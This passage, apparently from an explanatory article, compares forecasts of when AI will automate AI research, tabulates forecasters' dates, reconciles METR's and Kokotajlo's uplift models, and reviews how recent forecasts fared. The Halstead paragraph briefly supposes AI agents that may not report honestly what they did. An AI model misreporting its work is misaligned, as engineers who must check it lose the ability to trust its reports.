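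Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a conversation with Kokotajlo summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

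Some of the best reasons for later dates come from forecasters whose medians are early. Lifland mentions data as one possible bottleneck. In the AI Futures Model, training data improves in step with algorithms, but if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for human data, progress could be slower than the model predicts. Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought that looked more accurate.

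Halstead worries that AI may become technically very capable before it becomes trustworthy. If engineers still have to check whether an agent did what they asked and reported it honestly, uplift might grow more slowly than it does now. A trend measured while people are doing the checking could easily miss this slowdown. Partly for this reason, Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

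A shortage of chips could also cause a delay, since it is unclear from the data whether more AI labour can make up for it. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against a delay in 2027, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, and a year is short compared with Erdil's forecast.

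The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a different sceptical view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast their position with *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and change how they work. This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI companies, which use their own models before anyone else does. AI research could therefore stop needing people long before most of the economy does.

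### The dates side by side

The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. A date given alone is a median unless the entry says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Made in | Threshold | Date or probability | Could research go on without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 (target) | Not necessarily |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Not necessarily |
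| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Not necessarily |
| METR | February 2026 | AI can do 99% of research tasks | 2032 | No, by assumption |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Not necessarily |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Not necessarily |
| Cotra | April 2026 | Adequacy | About 2028 (rough guess) | Yes, perhaps very slowly |
| Cotra | April 2026 | Parity | About 2030 (rough guess) | Yes, perhaps with a large loss |
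| Cotra | April 2026 | Supremacy | About 2031 (rough guess) | Yes, and faster |
| Clark | 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Not necessarily |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | Not necessarily |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Not necessarily |
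| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Yes, perhaps with a large loss |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Yes, perhaps with a large loss |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Yes |
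| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Yes |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Yes |

Some of these forecasts are compatible even though their dates are far apart, because they concern different milestones. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028, parity in 2030 and full automation of the economy in 2040. The forecasts also differ in their conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if nobody slowed AI development, so a law that paused development for two years would not prove its forecasts wrong.

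### What the forecasters disagree about

Kokotajlo's uplift forecast and METR's model use the same underlying equation, though they look very different. In METR's model, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), so uplift minus 1 is f ÷ (1 − f), the quantity that grows with effective compute. With the growth rates of early 2026 and the middle of Kwa's range for v, this quantity doubles about every 9 months, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months.

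We can use this to separate the disagreement from the difference in thresholds. The hand calculation from METR's model gives an uplift of about 2 in August 2026, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate:

- **Kokotajlo's doubling time, uplift of 20:** May 2028.
- **METR's doubling time, uplift of 20:** November 2029.
- **METR's doubling time, uplift of 100:** September 2031.

The forecasts are 40 months apart. The slower trend accounts for 18 of those months and the higher threshold for the other 22. Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding while METR's covers all AI research, so that difference may explain part of the 18 months. Kwa's range for v allows doubling times from about 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's estimate is within METR's range, at the fast end.

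Better uplift data could narrow this disagreement fairly soon. If uplift is 2 in August 2026 and keeps doubling at Kokotajlo's rate, it should be about 6 a year later, compared with about 3.5 at the slower rate. A careful study could detect that difference, but a survey in which respondents exaggerate by half might not.

It will be much harder to settle whether a few tasks will still need people after AI has taken over the rest. Kwa assumes that some always will, while the AI Futures Project assumes that AI eventually masters them all. Both assumptions fit today's data equally well, because AI is still far from mastering every task. Whether research can ever go on without people depends on which assumption is right, and trends in uplift can't show that.

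Forecasters also differ in how far they trust their models. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and definition, but Lifland gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive after October 2070. He evidently thinks the whole approach could be wrong in a way that more precise inputs would not fix.

### How recent forecasts have fared

In October 2026 Todd checked what various groups had predicted over the previous 18 months. Nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

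| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
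| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most but still greatly underestimated scores on the two tests. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that rise slowly at first can rise quickly later. Todd's later forecasts corrected both errors and were more accurate.

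Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026, her median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 40 hours, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

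This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast just because it sounds too fast. It is weaker evidence about when people will become unnecessary, since the questions were about test scores, revenue and solved problems. Forecasters did much better on slower-moving matters. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and AI had to become useful in messy real work before it could have such an effect.

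Forecasts of uplift have a more mixed record. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that uplift was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and it had also lowered its estimate of uplift when the scenario began. Three months later, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario, according to METR's figures. Real progress between August and November can't explain most of that swing. The forecasters had learned that their estimate of current uplift was wrong, and they changed their forecast dates as a result.
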